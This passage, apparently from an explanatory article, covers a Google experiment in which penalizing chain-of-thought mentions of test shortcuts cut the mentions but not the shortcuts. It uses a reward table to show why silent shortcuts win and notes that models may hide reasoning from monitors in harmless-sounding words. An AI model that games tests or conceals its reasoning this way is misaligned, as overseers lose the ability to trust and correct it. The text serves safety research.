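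The evidence comes from one small run that wasn't part of any model Google released. Google compared it with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden, and the mentions stayed roughly constant in that run. This supports the conclusion that pressure on the text caused the drop in mentions. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, because reinforcement learning alone can increase them when they earn rewards.

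A simple calculation shows why such a penalty can fail. Suppose a solution earns 1 point if it passes the tests, and the model loses 0.6 points if its reasoning mentions a shortcut. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time and a shortcut passes 90% of the time. The average rewards are then:

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Solves the problem honestly | 0.4 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
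| Takes a shortcut silently | 0.9 |

The numbers are invented, but the silent shortcut gets the most reward whatever the size of the penalty, because the penalty reduces the reward for the open shortcut and not for the silent one. Training therefore favors the silent shortcut as long as shortcuts pass more often than honest work. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior got more reward.

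The calculation assumes that the model can take the shortcut without writing about it. That is plausible for a simple trick, which may need only a few forward passes. A shortcut that takes many dependent steps may be impossible to work out without writing, so penalizing the text could prevent it. The penalty could also teach the model to describe the same steps in harmless-sounding words, which would be harder for a monitor to catch.

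Dragan and Popa give the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Developers can instead block the shortcut or ensure that models gain nothing from it. For example, when researchers removed the project history from SWE-Bench Pro, coding agents could no longer copy the official fix from that history, no matter what they wrote in their reasoning.
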